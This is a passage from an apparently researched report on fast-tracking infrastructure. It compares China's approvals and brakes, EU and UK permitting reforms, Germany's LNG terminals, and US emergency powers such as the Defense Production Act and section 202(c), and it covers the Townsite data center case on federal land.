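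2. The provincial government approves the requisition and the change from farmland to building land. Larger sites can need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.
3. The county pays the collective and the households at a rate set for the area, clears the land and connects roads, water and power.
4. It sells the company a right to use the land for up to 50 years, often at a low price to attract the factory.
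5. The company files an environmental assessment. The law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full report and 30 on a short one, and they can do this while other offices review the rest of the project.

Villagers can contest the compensation, but a lawsuit rarely stops the requisition. The process resembles an American quick take, but counties can use it for private factories much more freely than American states can since *Kelo*, and the government that takes the land also profits from the factory through taxes and later land sales. Since 2020 the law has listed the public purposes that justify a requisition, but the list includes developing whole tracts of land under an approved plan, which covers most industrial parks.

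Chinese officials also have personal reasons to approve projects quickly. Their superiors judge them partly on targets for growth and investment, and they move to a new post every few years. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih and colleagues later found no such link for the Party's top ranks, where connections and education mattered more. But even officials with no promotion in sight can want a factory for its tax revenue.

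In China, an environmental assessment usually changes a project's design or location and seldom stops it. Environmental groups can sue polluters but have little scope to sue the agency that issued the permit, which is the main kind of environmental lawsuit in the United States. Street protest is therefore the stronger check. After protests in Xiamen in 2007, the authorities moved a planned chemical plant to the Gulei peninsula, about 60 miles away. The plant had explosions in 2013 and 2015, and the second forced tens of thousands of people to evacuate. Opponents have also stopped at least two nuclear fuel projects, in Guangdong in 2013 and Jiangsu in 2016, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Nuclear Power*.

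### China's own brakes

The Chinese system can also be very slow. The third reactor at Haiyang got approval for preliminary work in March 2009. The environment ministry cleared it for construction in 2014 and the nuclear regulator approved it in 2015. The State Council did not give final approval until April 2022, after a wait of 13 years, close to SunZia's. Workers poured the first concrete three months later.

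Some of that wait goes back to the Fukushima accident in Japan. The State Council stopped approving reactors five days after the accident, in March 2011, and resumed in October 2012. Inland projects, which would draw cooling water from rivers and lakes, never restarted. Bernardi and Huang (2024), in *China is building half of the world's new nuclear power*, count 185 cancelled inland units with 201 gigawatts of capacity, more than the 172 gigawatts the United States has cancelled in its whole history. They infer the cancellations from four years without progress, so Beijing could revive some projects. Most were also at an early stage and might never have gone ahead.

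Beijing also has to restrain local governments, because the incentives that make them approve projects quickly also make them build too much. After provinces gained the power to approve coal plants in late 2014, they approved far more than the country needed. The central government then cancelled or postponed about 150 gigawatts of coal capacity in its plan for 2016 to 2020. Local governments also rushed to build data centers after 2022, and many stood mostly idle. By 2025, central planners were reviewing new projects and trying to pool the unused computing power. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months.

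These brakes work through political decisions, which companies have no practical way to challenge in court. A Chinese developer faces less legal friction than an American one but can lose a project suddenly when policy changes. Forecasts that authoritarian states will gain most from an industrial explosion need to account for that risk too.

Approval also isn't currently limiting reactor construction in China. The World Nuclear Association's *China* reports that the government approved more than 12 gigawatts in each year from 2022 to 2025. Construction started on 5.0, 6.2, 8.7 and 10.2 gigawatts in those years, or about 30 of the more than 48 gigawatts approved. Some lag is normal because construction follows approval, and the gap was narrowing. China still fell about 8 gigawatts short of its target of 70 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2025.

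### Europe's faster lanes

The European Union has kept environmental review and moved part of it to an earlier stage. Under a 2023 directive, each country maps "acceleration areas" where wind or solar farms should do little harm, and assesses the whole plan's environmental effects once. A project inside such an area that follows the plan's protective measures normally needs no environmental assessment of its own. Officials have 45 days to check it for serious effects that the plan missed. Permitting for projects on land should take no more than 12 months inside these areas and 24 months outside them.

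EU law forbids a project that would damage a protected habitat unless there is no reasonable alternative, there are imperative reasons of overriding public interest, and the developer compensates for the damage. The Renewable Energy Directive requires officials to presume that renewable energy projects meet the public interest condition. A wind farm must still meet the other two, so officials can reject it if the developer has a harmless site nearby.

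EU governments have been slow to put these rules into practice. In September 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 26 of the 27 member states for missing the first deadline to adopt the permit rules into national law.

Germany acted earlier and provides the best evidence that such measures increase approvals. It applied the public interest presumption to renewables in July 2022, required its states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind, and used an emergency EU rule of December 2022 to skip assessments in areas that planners had already studied. Approvals of onshore wind rose from about 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 14 in 2024, though higher guaranteed prices also contributed. Only about 3 gigawatts of new turbines began operating in 2024, because financing, delivery and construction take roughly two years after a permit is granted.

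Britain changed its procedure later. The average time to get consent for nationally significant infrastructure, which ministers decide on instead of local councils, rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021. Opponents then took 58% of the decisions to court, according to the government. The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, drops the compulsory consultation before an application and gives opponents fewer attempts to revive a hopeless case. Developers can also pay into a fund for nature restoration instead of offsetting each project's damage separately, and households near new pylons get money off their electricity bills. A separate rule lets large data centers apply to ministers. It is too early to measure the effects of these changes, because most projects that started under the new rules are still in the application stage.

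### Germany's LNG terminals

Germany came closest to wartime speed in 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, it supplied about half of Germany's gas, and Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the country would build two. The first, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December, less than ten months later.

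The LNG Acceleration Act came into force on 1 June. It applied to a list of named sites and changed the normal procedure in four ways:

- Floating terminals needed no environmental impact assessment if an assessment would delay gas that could help avert a shortage. EU law already allowed such exemptions in exceptional cases.
- Officials displayed the application for one week and accepted objections for one more week, where the usual periods are about a month each.
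- The law declared the terminals to be in the overriding public interest.
- Objectors could sue only in the Federal Administrative Court, with no appeal, and construction continued in the meantime.

The right to sue remained, as did much of nature protection law. Environmental groups brought several cases, and the court rejected those that could have stopped the gas flow.

The act can't explain all of the speed, because workers drove the first pile at Wilhelmshaven on 5 May, almost four weeks before it took effect. Officials had allowed an early start under existing law. The terminal was an existing ship, so builders needed only a jetty and about 16 miles of pipeline. The state chartered the ships and took on the commercial risk, much as Washington had done with factories in 1941. In 2020 the energy company Uniper had shelved a terminal at the same port because too few customers wanted to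 book capacity. A guaranteed buyer would probably have sped up that project more than any legal waiver.

Later terminals are a useful comparison because they had the same law but less urgency. Brunsbüttel opened within weeks of Wilhelmshaven. The terminal at Mukran, on the Baltic island of Rügen, reached regular operation only in September 2024, after protests and lawsuits, and a second one at Wilhelmshaven took until 2025. The ship for Stade, near Hamburg, arrived in March 2024 but was still not operating a year later because of a dispute between the state company and the local operator. Gas was no longer scarce by then, and German terminals handled only about 8% of the country's gas imports in 2024. Critics had warned that the exemptions would let Germany build more terminals than it needed, and the low use makes that criticism reasonable.

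Scholz wanted the "new German speed" to become normal, but only parts of it spread. Germany extended the public interest clause to wind farms and power lines, and let them skip environmental assessments in areas planners had already studied. The one-week comment periods and the blanket exemption for named projects mostly remained limited to gas projects. A single court had heard legal challenges to German power lines for years before 2022, yet the SuedLink line still took more than a decade to reach construction.

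## Emergency powers a government can use in peacetime

Germany's parliament passed a law in 2022 to get gas terminals built faster. An American president who wants to move that quickly without waiting for Congress must rely on an existing law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that an emergency alone does not give the president power over private industry.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies had refused to pay a raise recommended by a federal board unless the government allowed larger price increases than officials would accept. The companies sued, and on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The workers then struck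 for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a court will rarely stop him.
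2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress can limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had considered and rejected a presidential seizure power when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947. The act instead let presidents ask a court to suspend a dangerous strike for 80 days, which Truman chose not to do.

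A president who wants to speed up construction today therefore needs a statute that covers the order. The main candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War.

### What a priority order compels

Three of the DPA's seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes lapsed in 1953. Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, is the closest remaining equivalent of the wartime controls on materials.

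When the Defense Department places a "rated" order for transformers for a base, the manufacturer must accept it if it normally sells that product, schedule it ahead of unrated work where necessary to meet the delivery date, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. There are only two ratings, and the department reserves the higher one for a few programs, which limits the kind of overuse that ruined the A-1 rating in 1941. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same maximum as for cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan.

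The government can also make suppliers fill a private company's order first if the order serves national defense, which the Defense Production Act (DPA) defines to include energy production and critical infrastructure. A 1975 amendment separately lets the president allocate equipment to maximize domestic energy supplies. In January 2001 the government used the DPA to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a California utility close to bankruptcy.

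A rating changes who waits, but it doesn't produce more transformers. Suppose a factory makes 10 transformers a month and has 290 on order, so a new customer's 20 would be ready after 31 months. A rating moves those 20 to the front and they are ready after two months. Each of the 20 arrives 29 months sooner, and each of the other 290 arrives two months later:

$$20 \times 29 = 290 \times 2 = 580$$

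Priority orders don't change the total waiting time. They still help if the favored project was waiting only for its transformers and the others had time to spare, but an official would need to know a lot about every project to be sure of that.

During COVID-19 the government gave vaccine makers priority ratings, which displaced other work. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon warned of a shortage of its treatment for a serious eye disease because its contract manufacturer had to make vaccines first. The best-known order, which required General Motors to build ventilators, probably changed less, because GM was already preparing to make them with a smaller manufacturer when Trump issued the order in March 2020.

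In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that fire without human involvement. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order, and Anthropic sued.

If the department had gone ahead, the main dispute would probably have been over what counts as Anthropic's product. Under the priority rules, a company can refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government could have argued that it wanted the same model as other customers. Anthropic could have answered that it had never sold a model without its limits on use. No court has decided whether a priority order can remove a seller's limits on use.

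### Money under Title III

Title III lets the government pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. It is a smaller version of what the Defense Plant Corporation did in the 1940s. For example, a government promise to buy part of a new transformer factory's output reduces the risk that the boom ends before the factory pays for itself.

For most of this aid, the president must first sign a determination that the product is essential to national defense and that industry won't supply enough of it in time without help. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortfall also need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. Biden did so in February 2023, and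 Trump in each of several energy determinations in April 2026.

A determination makes a product eligible for funding but does not provide any. In June 2022 Biden signed five, covering transformers and other grid equipment, solar panels, heat pumps, insulation and equipment for making hydrogen. Congress then provided $500 million for DPA projects in the Inflation Reduction Act, and the first awards, worth $169 million, went to heat pump factories. Utilities and manufacturers asked for a separate $1 billion for transformers but did not get it, and large transformers were still scarce three years later.

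The April 2026 determinations covered grid equipment, coal, natural gas and large energy infrastructure. Their effect will again depend on funding. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, mostly for munitions, minerals, chemicals and other military supplies. The four largest technology companies spent that much in about two weeks in the third quarter of 2026, so public money would matter far less to them than to their suppliers.

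The government has also begun buying shares under Title III, which does not explicitly allow such purchases. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for some of its products. The price guarantee closely resembles the wartime contracts that persuaded Alcoa to expand.

### What happens on 11 December

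Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to 11 December. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to Mondaq (2026), so the DPA was still in force in early December. Government funding also expires on 11 December, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension, into January or March 2027, as one of the likely outcomes.

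If Congress misses the deadline, the power to issue new priority orders and Title III aid would lapse, but existing contracts would continue. Four sections have no expiry date:

- the ban on using the act to impose wage or price controls without a joint resolution of Congress;
- the protection from liability for companies that obey an order;
- the rules for voluntary agreements between competing firms;
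- the review of foreign investments.

The voluntary agreements are a modern version of Roosevelt's decision to postpone antitrust cases. They let rivals share information and plan production with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked them for munitions in June 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

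Lapses in the Defense Production Act are inconvenient, but the government can work around them. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on older military procurement laws. It lapsed again in October and November 2025.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but no matching Senate bill existed by mid-August. Its main changes are as follows:

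| | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| When the president can issue priority orders | When he considers it necessary for national defense | Only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
| Who approves Title III purchases and subsidies | The president | A member of the DPA's interagency committee |
| Large Title III purchases and subsidies | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless waived | Notice to Congress above $100 million, with no waiver |
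| Money the DPA fund can carry over | $750 million a year | $2 billion a year |
| Government shareholdings | No explicit rule | Below 15% of a company |

The new condition on priority orders is weaker than it looks, since the president can declare a national emergency himself. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to the annual defense bill with a stricter version, which would generally stop a president from controlling the civilian supply of a material for more than a year.

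H.R. 7688 would also let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up permits for infrastructure that produces critical minerals or technologies. The bill doesn't specify which regulations are relevant. As worded, the power covers regulations but not statutes, so it could shorten an agency's procedures but probably could not suspend the Endangered Species Act. The bill doesn't mention state or local rules.

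### The national energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration allows the president to use powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies in more than a hundred other provisions, but it creates no new ones. Congress can end an emergency by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In February 2025, the Senate voted 52–47 against ending the energy emergency.

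The order directed agencies to look for emergency powers that could speed up energy projects, including faster procedures for wetland permits and endangered species reviews. It defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower, geothermal heat and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power.

In April 2025 the Interior Department used the declaration to shorten its environmental reviews to about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for an environmental impact statement. The first project was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which the department approved after an 11-day review. The company still needed Utah's permission to restart the mill that would process the ore, so federal approval no longer determined the project's timeline.

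The procedure could save much more time on a project that needs a full impact statement. Earlier, the longest schedule under BAAJA for a solar farm on federal land came to 1,000 days. The farm can't use the emergency procedure, but a geothermal plant on the same land could, and its schedule would be

$$30 + 28 + 90 + 150 = 298 \text{ days}$$

Drilling the wells and ordering the turbine might then take longer than the permits.

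NEPA itself has no emergency exception. The shortened reviews rely on a long-standing practice that lets agencies make "alternative arrangements" when they can't wait for a full review, so opponents can argue that a shortage expected years from now doesn't justify a shortened one. BAAJA has reduced the risk this argument poses to developers, who can now keep building while the agency corrects a faulty 28-day study.

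### Michigan v. Department of Energy

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run during a war or an emergency. Congress passed it in 1935 with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. According to National Law Review, the department issued 21 such orders from 1977 to 2024, each for a short crisis such as a heat wave or hurricane, and 61 in the two years after.

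The Department of Energy's recent rate of emergency orders is about 70 times the earlier annual rate, but the comparison exaggerates the change because orders that conflict with environmental rules last at most 90 days and the department has to keep renewing them. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) counts more than 40 orders since May 2025 that delayed the retirement of power plants. The department has done this at seven plants. The larger change is that the department now uses the power to keep plants open indefinitely, which it had not done before.

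J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, was the first. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025 and had spent years arranging replacements. Michigan regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan after finding that the new sources would more than make up for the lost power. On 23 May the Department of Energy ordered the company to keep the plant available for 90 days. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) recounts that it declared an emergency in parts of the Midwest because of "a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities" and other causes.

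Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups asked the Department of Energy to reconsider, as the law requires, and then sued. On 11 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

The court began with the structure of section 202, which has three levels. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily through regional grid operators. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a generator to connect and sell power, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department act without a request, notice or a hearing. If the department could use 202(c) for ordinary planning problems, the limits in the other two would mean little. States have also decided for almost a century which plants utilities build and close.

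The judges concluded that an emergency exists only when inadequate supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action, and the department has to act because the state can't or won't do so in time. The harm itself can be years away, as in their example of a failing nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now.

The department offered two justifications, and both failed:

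- It first cited possible shortfalls in summer 2025. But the reliability report it relied on found that MISO had enough resources for normal peak demand, and the department acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity for the summer. The order said nothing specific about how large a shortfall might be, where it might happen or how likely it was.
- It later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court considered this even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators deal with such risks through regular planning.

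The department's 1981 rule described an emergency as an unexpected shortage, and officials said then that the power was not meant to "replace prudent utility planning and system expansion". The court also warned that ordering a plant to stay open can discourage new ones, because the extra supply holds down the price that would pay for them. If so, heavy use of 202(c) could slow the construction of new power supply.

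The court cancelled the order 476 days after it was issued and more than a year after it had expired. The plant had kept running throughout. In 1952, the steel companies got a final ruling in 55 days. A government can keep a policy in force for a long time before a court rules by issuing short orders and renewing them, especially since the statute protects companies that obey an order even if a court later cancels it.

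The department issued its seventh order for Campbell on 13 November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The department and a coalition of states led by West Virginia had asked the full court to rehear the case. The states argued that the ruling limited federal power "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused on 4 December (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The department can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and opponents have to challenge each of the other orders separately.

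FERC is still considering how to divide the cost of the orders. In May 2026 the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, and opponents estimated much more, according to Inside Climate News. By November the company said it had spent over $300 million. The first figure may subtract the plant's earnings from selling power. The company joined the case mainly to protect its right to recover its costs from electricity customers across the region.

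The orders have kept a useful but limited amount of power available. When the orders covered six plants, Utility Dive counted about 4,300 megawatts, about half the data center capacity that developers started building in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But that power is available now, while a new gas turbine takes about four years to arrive.

Data centers could themselves cause an emergency, since the statute lists "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" as a cause. But under the court's reading, the department would also have to show that the state would not prevent the shortfall. A state that pauses new grid connections, as Texas did in August, is already preventing one by making data centers wait.

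### The wartime powers and their successors

| Wartime power | Nearest living statute | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Put war orders first | DPA Title I | It moves buyers in the queue but adds no capacity. |
| Ration metals among all users | DPA Title I | The president must first find that the material is scarce and that defense can't get enough without serious harm to the civilian market. No agency has the staff or the reporting system of 1943. |
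| Ban nonessential construction | Perhaps DPA Title I, through control of materials | No president has tried this since the Korean War. |
| Fix prices and wages | None; the DPA only bans hoarding scarce goods | Congress would have to authorize controls first. |
| Seize plants | Military Selective Service Act | It applies when a company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces or nuclear weapons, not to labor disputes in general. |
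| Impose terms to end strikes | Taft–Hartley Act | A court can suspend a strike for 80 days, but nobody can impose a settlement. |
| Steer workers with the draft | Selective Service registration | Congress would have to restore the draft. |
| Pay for private plants | DPA Title III | Congress has to provide the money. |
| Direct electricity supplies | Section 202(c) | In peacetime it needs an immediate risk that the state won't deal with. |
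| Take land quickly | Declaration of Taking Act | Congress must have authorized the government to acquire land for the purpose. |

Gaps in a government's emergency powers can be legal or practical. A president could probably already ration copper under Title I of the Defense Production Act, but the War Production Board needed three attempts and more than a year to learn how to do it.

### Whether any of them overrides zoning

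None of these statutes mentions zoning, which has become the main local obstacle for data centers. If a county refused to rezone farmland for a data center that the Defense Department wants, a priority order would require the developer and its suppliers to put the project first, but it would not bind the county. The DPA's definition of a "person" includes local governments, so the department might be able to place a rated order with a city-owned water utility. But a rezoning is a vote by elected officials, not a product or service, and the rule that the federal government can't make local officials run its programs also applies to the DPA.

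The developer might instead start building without permission and rely on the DPA's protection from liability. That protection covers damages and penalties that result from obeying an order, such as damages claimed by a customer whose delivery is late. Even if a court extended the protection to zoning fines, the county could still ask for an injunction, which is neither damages nor a penalty.

The government came closest to testing this in April 2020, when local health officials were closing meat plants with COVID-19 outbreaks. Trump signed an order under the DPA to keep the plants running, and Labor Department officials claimed that states and localities could not close plants that followed federal guidance. The Agriculture Department never issued a binding order to a plant, so no court decided whether such an order would have overridden the local officials. Most plants reopened, which suggests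 that the threat of federal action can work even where the law is unclear.

Section 202(c) goes further than the DPA because it protects a company that must break a state or local environmental law to obey an order. If the Energy Department ordered a data center's gas turbines to run, the operator could exceed their air permit limits for 90 days at a time. But the order would apply only to generators already installed, and it is doubtful whether zoning or noise rules count as environmental law.

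Federal ownership shielded many war plants from zoning and is still the only reliable way around it. A private factory funded under Title III still needs its local permits. Unless Congress passes a new siting law, a president who wanted to overrule a county would have to put the project on federal property.

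## Federal land, special zones and friendlier jurisdictions

A builder who moves to federal property deals with one landlord, who also issues the main permit, and faces no zoning vote. But the project becomes subject to NEPA, which most data centers on private land avoid. The builder still needs electricity, and neighbors may still oppose the project.

If a county is willing to host a data center, the law probably delays it by a year at most, so moving the project to federal land, a special zone or a friendlier jurisdiction gains little. Moving makes more sense once a local government has refused the project.

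### The July 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 to speed up permits for AI data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new demand. The text, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also covers the power lines and turbines that supply them and factories that make parts such as chips and transformers. The main instructions to agencies were to:

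- find or create categorical exclusions from NEPA for such projects;
- presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA;
- consult the wildlife agencies once on ten years of common construction work, instead of separately for each project;
- offer sites on land run by the Interior and Energy Departments, and lease land on military bases.

The order also revoked one President Biden had signed six months earlier, which had offered federal sites too but expected developers to bring clean power. Trump's order applies only as far as existing law allows, so any time it saves must come from choices agencies could already make.

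### The Energy Department's four sites

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The government has owned all four for decades, and Oak Ridge is part of the land that Groves took in 1942. Uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge and Paducah once used enormous amounts of power, so both have strong links to the grid. Parts of the sites are contaminated, which limits where developers can build.

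In April 2025 the department hoped that construction would begin by the end of the year and that data centers would be running by the end of 2027, but at the end of 2025 it was still collecting proposals. KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), an opinion article published that December, still described the four sites as places for "potential private data-center development". A private owner can sell to the first good bidder, while the department has to run a competition, negotiate a lease and complete an environmental review.

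A company can move sooner by asking the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) for a particular parcel. KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight* cites the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, which counted at least 17 such applications for data centers in six western states. The group found over 30 more for related roads, pipelines and water supply, which may explain why NRDC's count of data centers is as high as 35.

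### Townsite, step by step

Townsite, next to Boulder City, Nevada, was the first data center approved on federal public land. Its developer, Townsite Solar 2, belongs to a Houston hedge fund and already had permission for a solar farm there.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | BLM studies and approves a solar farm with batteries on the federal parcel. |
| January 2025 | The company submits data center plans to BLM and the city at the same time, by its own account. |
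| May 2026 | The city's planning commission rejects a data center on city land, and the company later withdraws that application. |
| Late June 2026 | BLM approves the data center on the federal parcel without a new environmental study. |
| July 2026 | The city and conservation groups appeal. |
| 1 September 2026 | The Interior Board of Land Appeals halts the project with a stay. |
| 21 September 2026 | BLM asks the board to cancel the approval and send the case back. |
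| Mid-October 2026 | The approval ends, and BLM has to do a separate review. |
| 3 November 2026 | Nearly 71% of the city's voters reject data centers on a large area of city land. |

The Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026) reports that the developers turned to federal land after residents defeated them. The company disputes that order. The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land* partly supports the company, reporting that it was dealing with the Bureau of Land Management while its executives were still trying to win over residents at town halls. Either way, the federal parcel gave the company a second chance after the city refused.

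BLM approved the data center with a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a checklist that lets an agency reuse an old study when the new project is essentially the same. BLM called the data center "essentially like" the solar farm. According to the city's appeal, reported in Boise State Public Radio's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026), the solar farm would have sent power to the grid, while the data center would draw about three times as much power as the whole city, through the substation that supplies the city. The law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) describes a smaller flaw that also counted against BLM. BLM described both projects as taking "12 to 18 months" to build, which hid the increase from 12 months for the solar farm to 18 for the data center.

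The move to federal land also deprived the city of an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes that a lease of city land would have brought. The developer's last known rent payment to BLM for its parcel was $1,207.67, in 2023. That was for a solar project, and a data center might pay more, but the money would still not go to the city, which has to provide police and fire services. A lobbyist for the data center industry told The Spokesman-Review that local governments end up with a data center they didn't want and "none of the benefits".

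### The stay and what followed

The board halted the project because it found that the opponents would probably win and that construction would do lasting harm, while the company's losses from delay would be temporary. Judge David Gunter also wrote that the public interest in building data centers quickly did not outweigh a proper study, as KUNC's *In Nevada, a data center planned on public land is temporarily halted* reports. The July 2025 order, which BLM had cited, therefore did not prevent the halt.

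Patrick Donnelly of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that appealed, had expected to lose at this step. He called the board "a graveyard" because his group's appeals there had taken five years or more. The stay came 40 days after the city appealed.

The decision came from the board, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department, which also contains BLM. Some reports, including those of the Los Angeles Times and NRDC, describe it as a judge's decision, which makes it sound like a court ruling. Opponents can take a challenge to the board before going to federal court, or instead of doing so.

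Boulder City opposed BLM's request to cancel its own approval, pointing out that the request would lift the stay without committing BLM to a new study, public hearings or a formal role for the city, according to KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center* (2026). By mid-October the approval had been cancelled, and News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026) reported that the board had affirmed the need for a separate environmental review. The board never made a final ruling on whether BLM had broken the law. The project can still go ahead, and an unnamed BLM employee told KTNV that eventual approval was a foregone conclusion.

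The shortcut probably cost the company time. If it applied in January 2025, BLM took about 17 months to approve the project. An ordinary environmental assessment has a one-year limit and could have fitted inside that period. If BLM instead started one in mid-October 2026 and used the full year, a new approval would come about 16 months after the one the company lost. (The delay would be longer if BLM found that the project needed a full impact statement.)

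### Townsite under BAAJA

BAAJA's new limits on remedies would matter most if a case like Townsite went to court. Greenberg Traurig describes them as limits on federal courts, which suggests the board could still halt a project. But the Interior Secretary can take a case from the board or overrule its decisions, so opponents who rely on the board depend on a department that wants the data centers built.

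NRDC goes a little too far in arguing that judges could not stop construction even if the agency skipped the review completely, because claims under other federal laws can still stop work. Boulder City, for example, claimed that BLM had also violated the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, partly by failing to consult the city. If the city could prove only the NEPA violation, the company could keep building while BLM spent up to 180 days, a third of the planned construction time, on the missing study.

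Opponents also have less time to choose where to challenge an approval. If the 150-day limit for lawsuits runs from BLM's approval, a group that spends ten weeks getting a ruling from the board has about eleven weeks left to sue. Courts have not yet decided whether an appeal to the board pauses the limit.

Townsite's old approval ended a few weeks too early to qualify for BAAJA's permit protections. A new approval could qualify, and BLM would then find it much harder to withdraw than the old one, which it withdrew in September. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities told Utah Public Radio (*Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026) that the law gives the administration a two-year window to advance permits on public land, including for data centers.

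Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. One Democratic bill, from Representative Dina Titus, would require a new environmental review before a company could convert an existing land permit to a data center, but Trump could veto it.

### How much local law follows the builder

Zoning did not bind the government's own war plants, but a private tenant on federal land may have to follow some state and local rules. In a 1987 case about a private mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit. It assumed without deciding that the state could not dictate how the land was used. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act also requires companies with a right-of-way to follow state environmental and siting standards when these are stricter than federal ones.

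A data center on BLM land in Nevada would still need state air permits for its backup generators. Boulder City also argues that its zoning covers the Townsite parcel and doesn't allow data centers there, and neither the stay nor the October decision settled that question. Beatty Wozniak assumes that federal law overrides local zoning but warns developers to consult the city anyway, because Boulder City was one of the two sides that appealed.

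### Growth zones and freedom cities

Britain created "AI Growth Zones" in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire. A large fusion experiment there had recently closed, and the site had a strong grid connection. Developers in the zones still need planning permission from the local council or ministers, and opponents can still go to court. The government mainly offers help with grid connections, along with cheaper electricity in Scotland and parts of northern England, where wind farms often produce more than the grid can carry south.

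British ministers can overrule a council, but like BLM they can lose the time they save by skipping a study. In July 2025 they approved a data center at Iver, west of London, that the council had refused. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the approval should not stand because it had made an error in deciding not to require an environmental impact assessment.

American proposals would remove more steps, but they need Congress. The Institute for Progress has proposed "special compute zones" for very large AI data centers, where the government would coordinate permits and power in exchange for strong security. In 2023 Trump proposed up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land, and supporters have since argued for exempting them from many federal rules. Congress can override state and local law on federal land without the state's consent, so such a zone could in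 principle remove zoning, NEPA and most state permits together. Congress could instead waive those rules for a list of projects, as Germany did for its gas terminals.

A later government can also abolish a zone. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed zones with their own regulations, and American investors founded one called Próspera. A new government repealed the law in 2022, and the country's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The investors are claiming about $10.7 billion in compensation, but an award would not restore the zone's legal system.

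### Building in the Gulf

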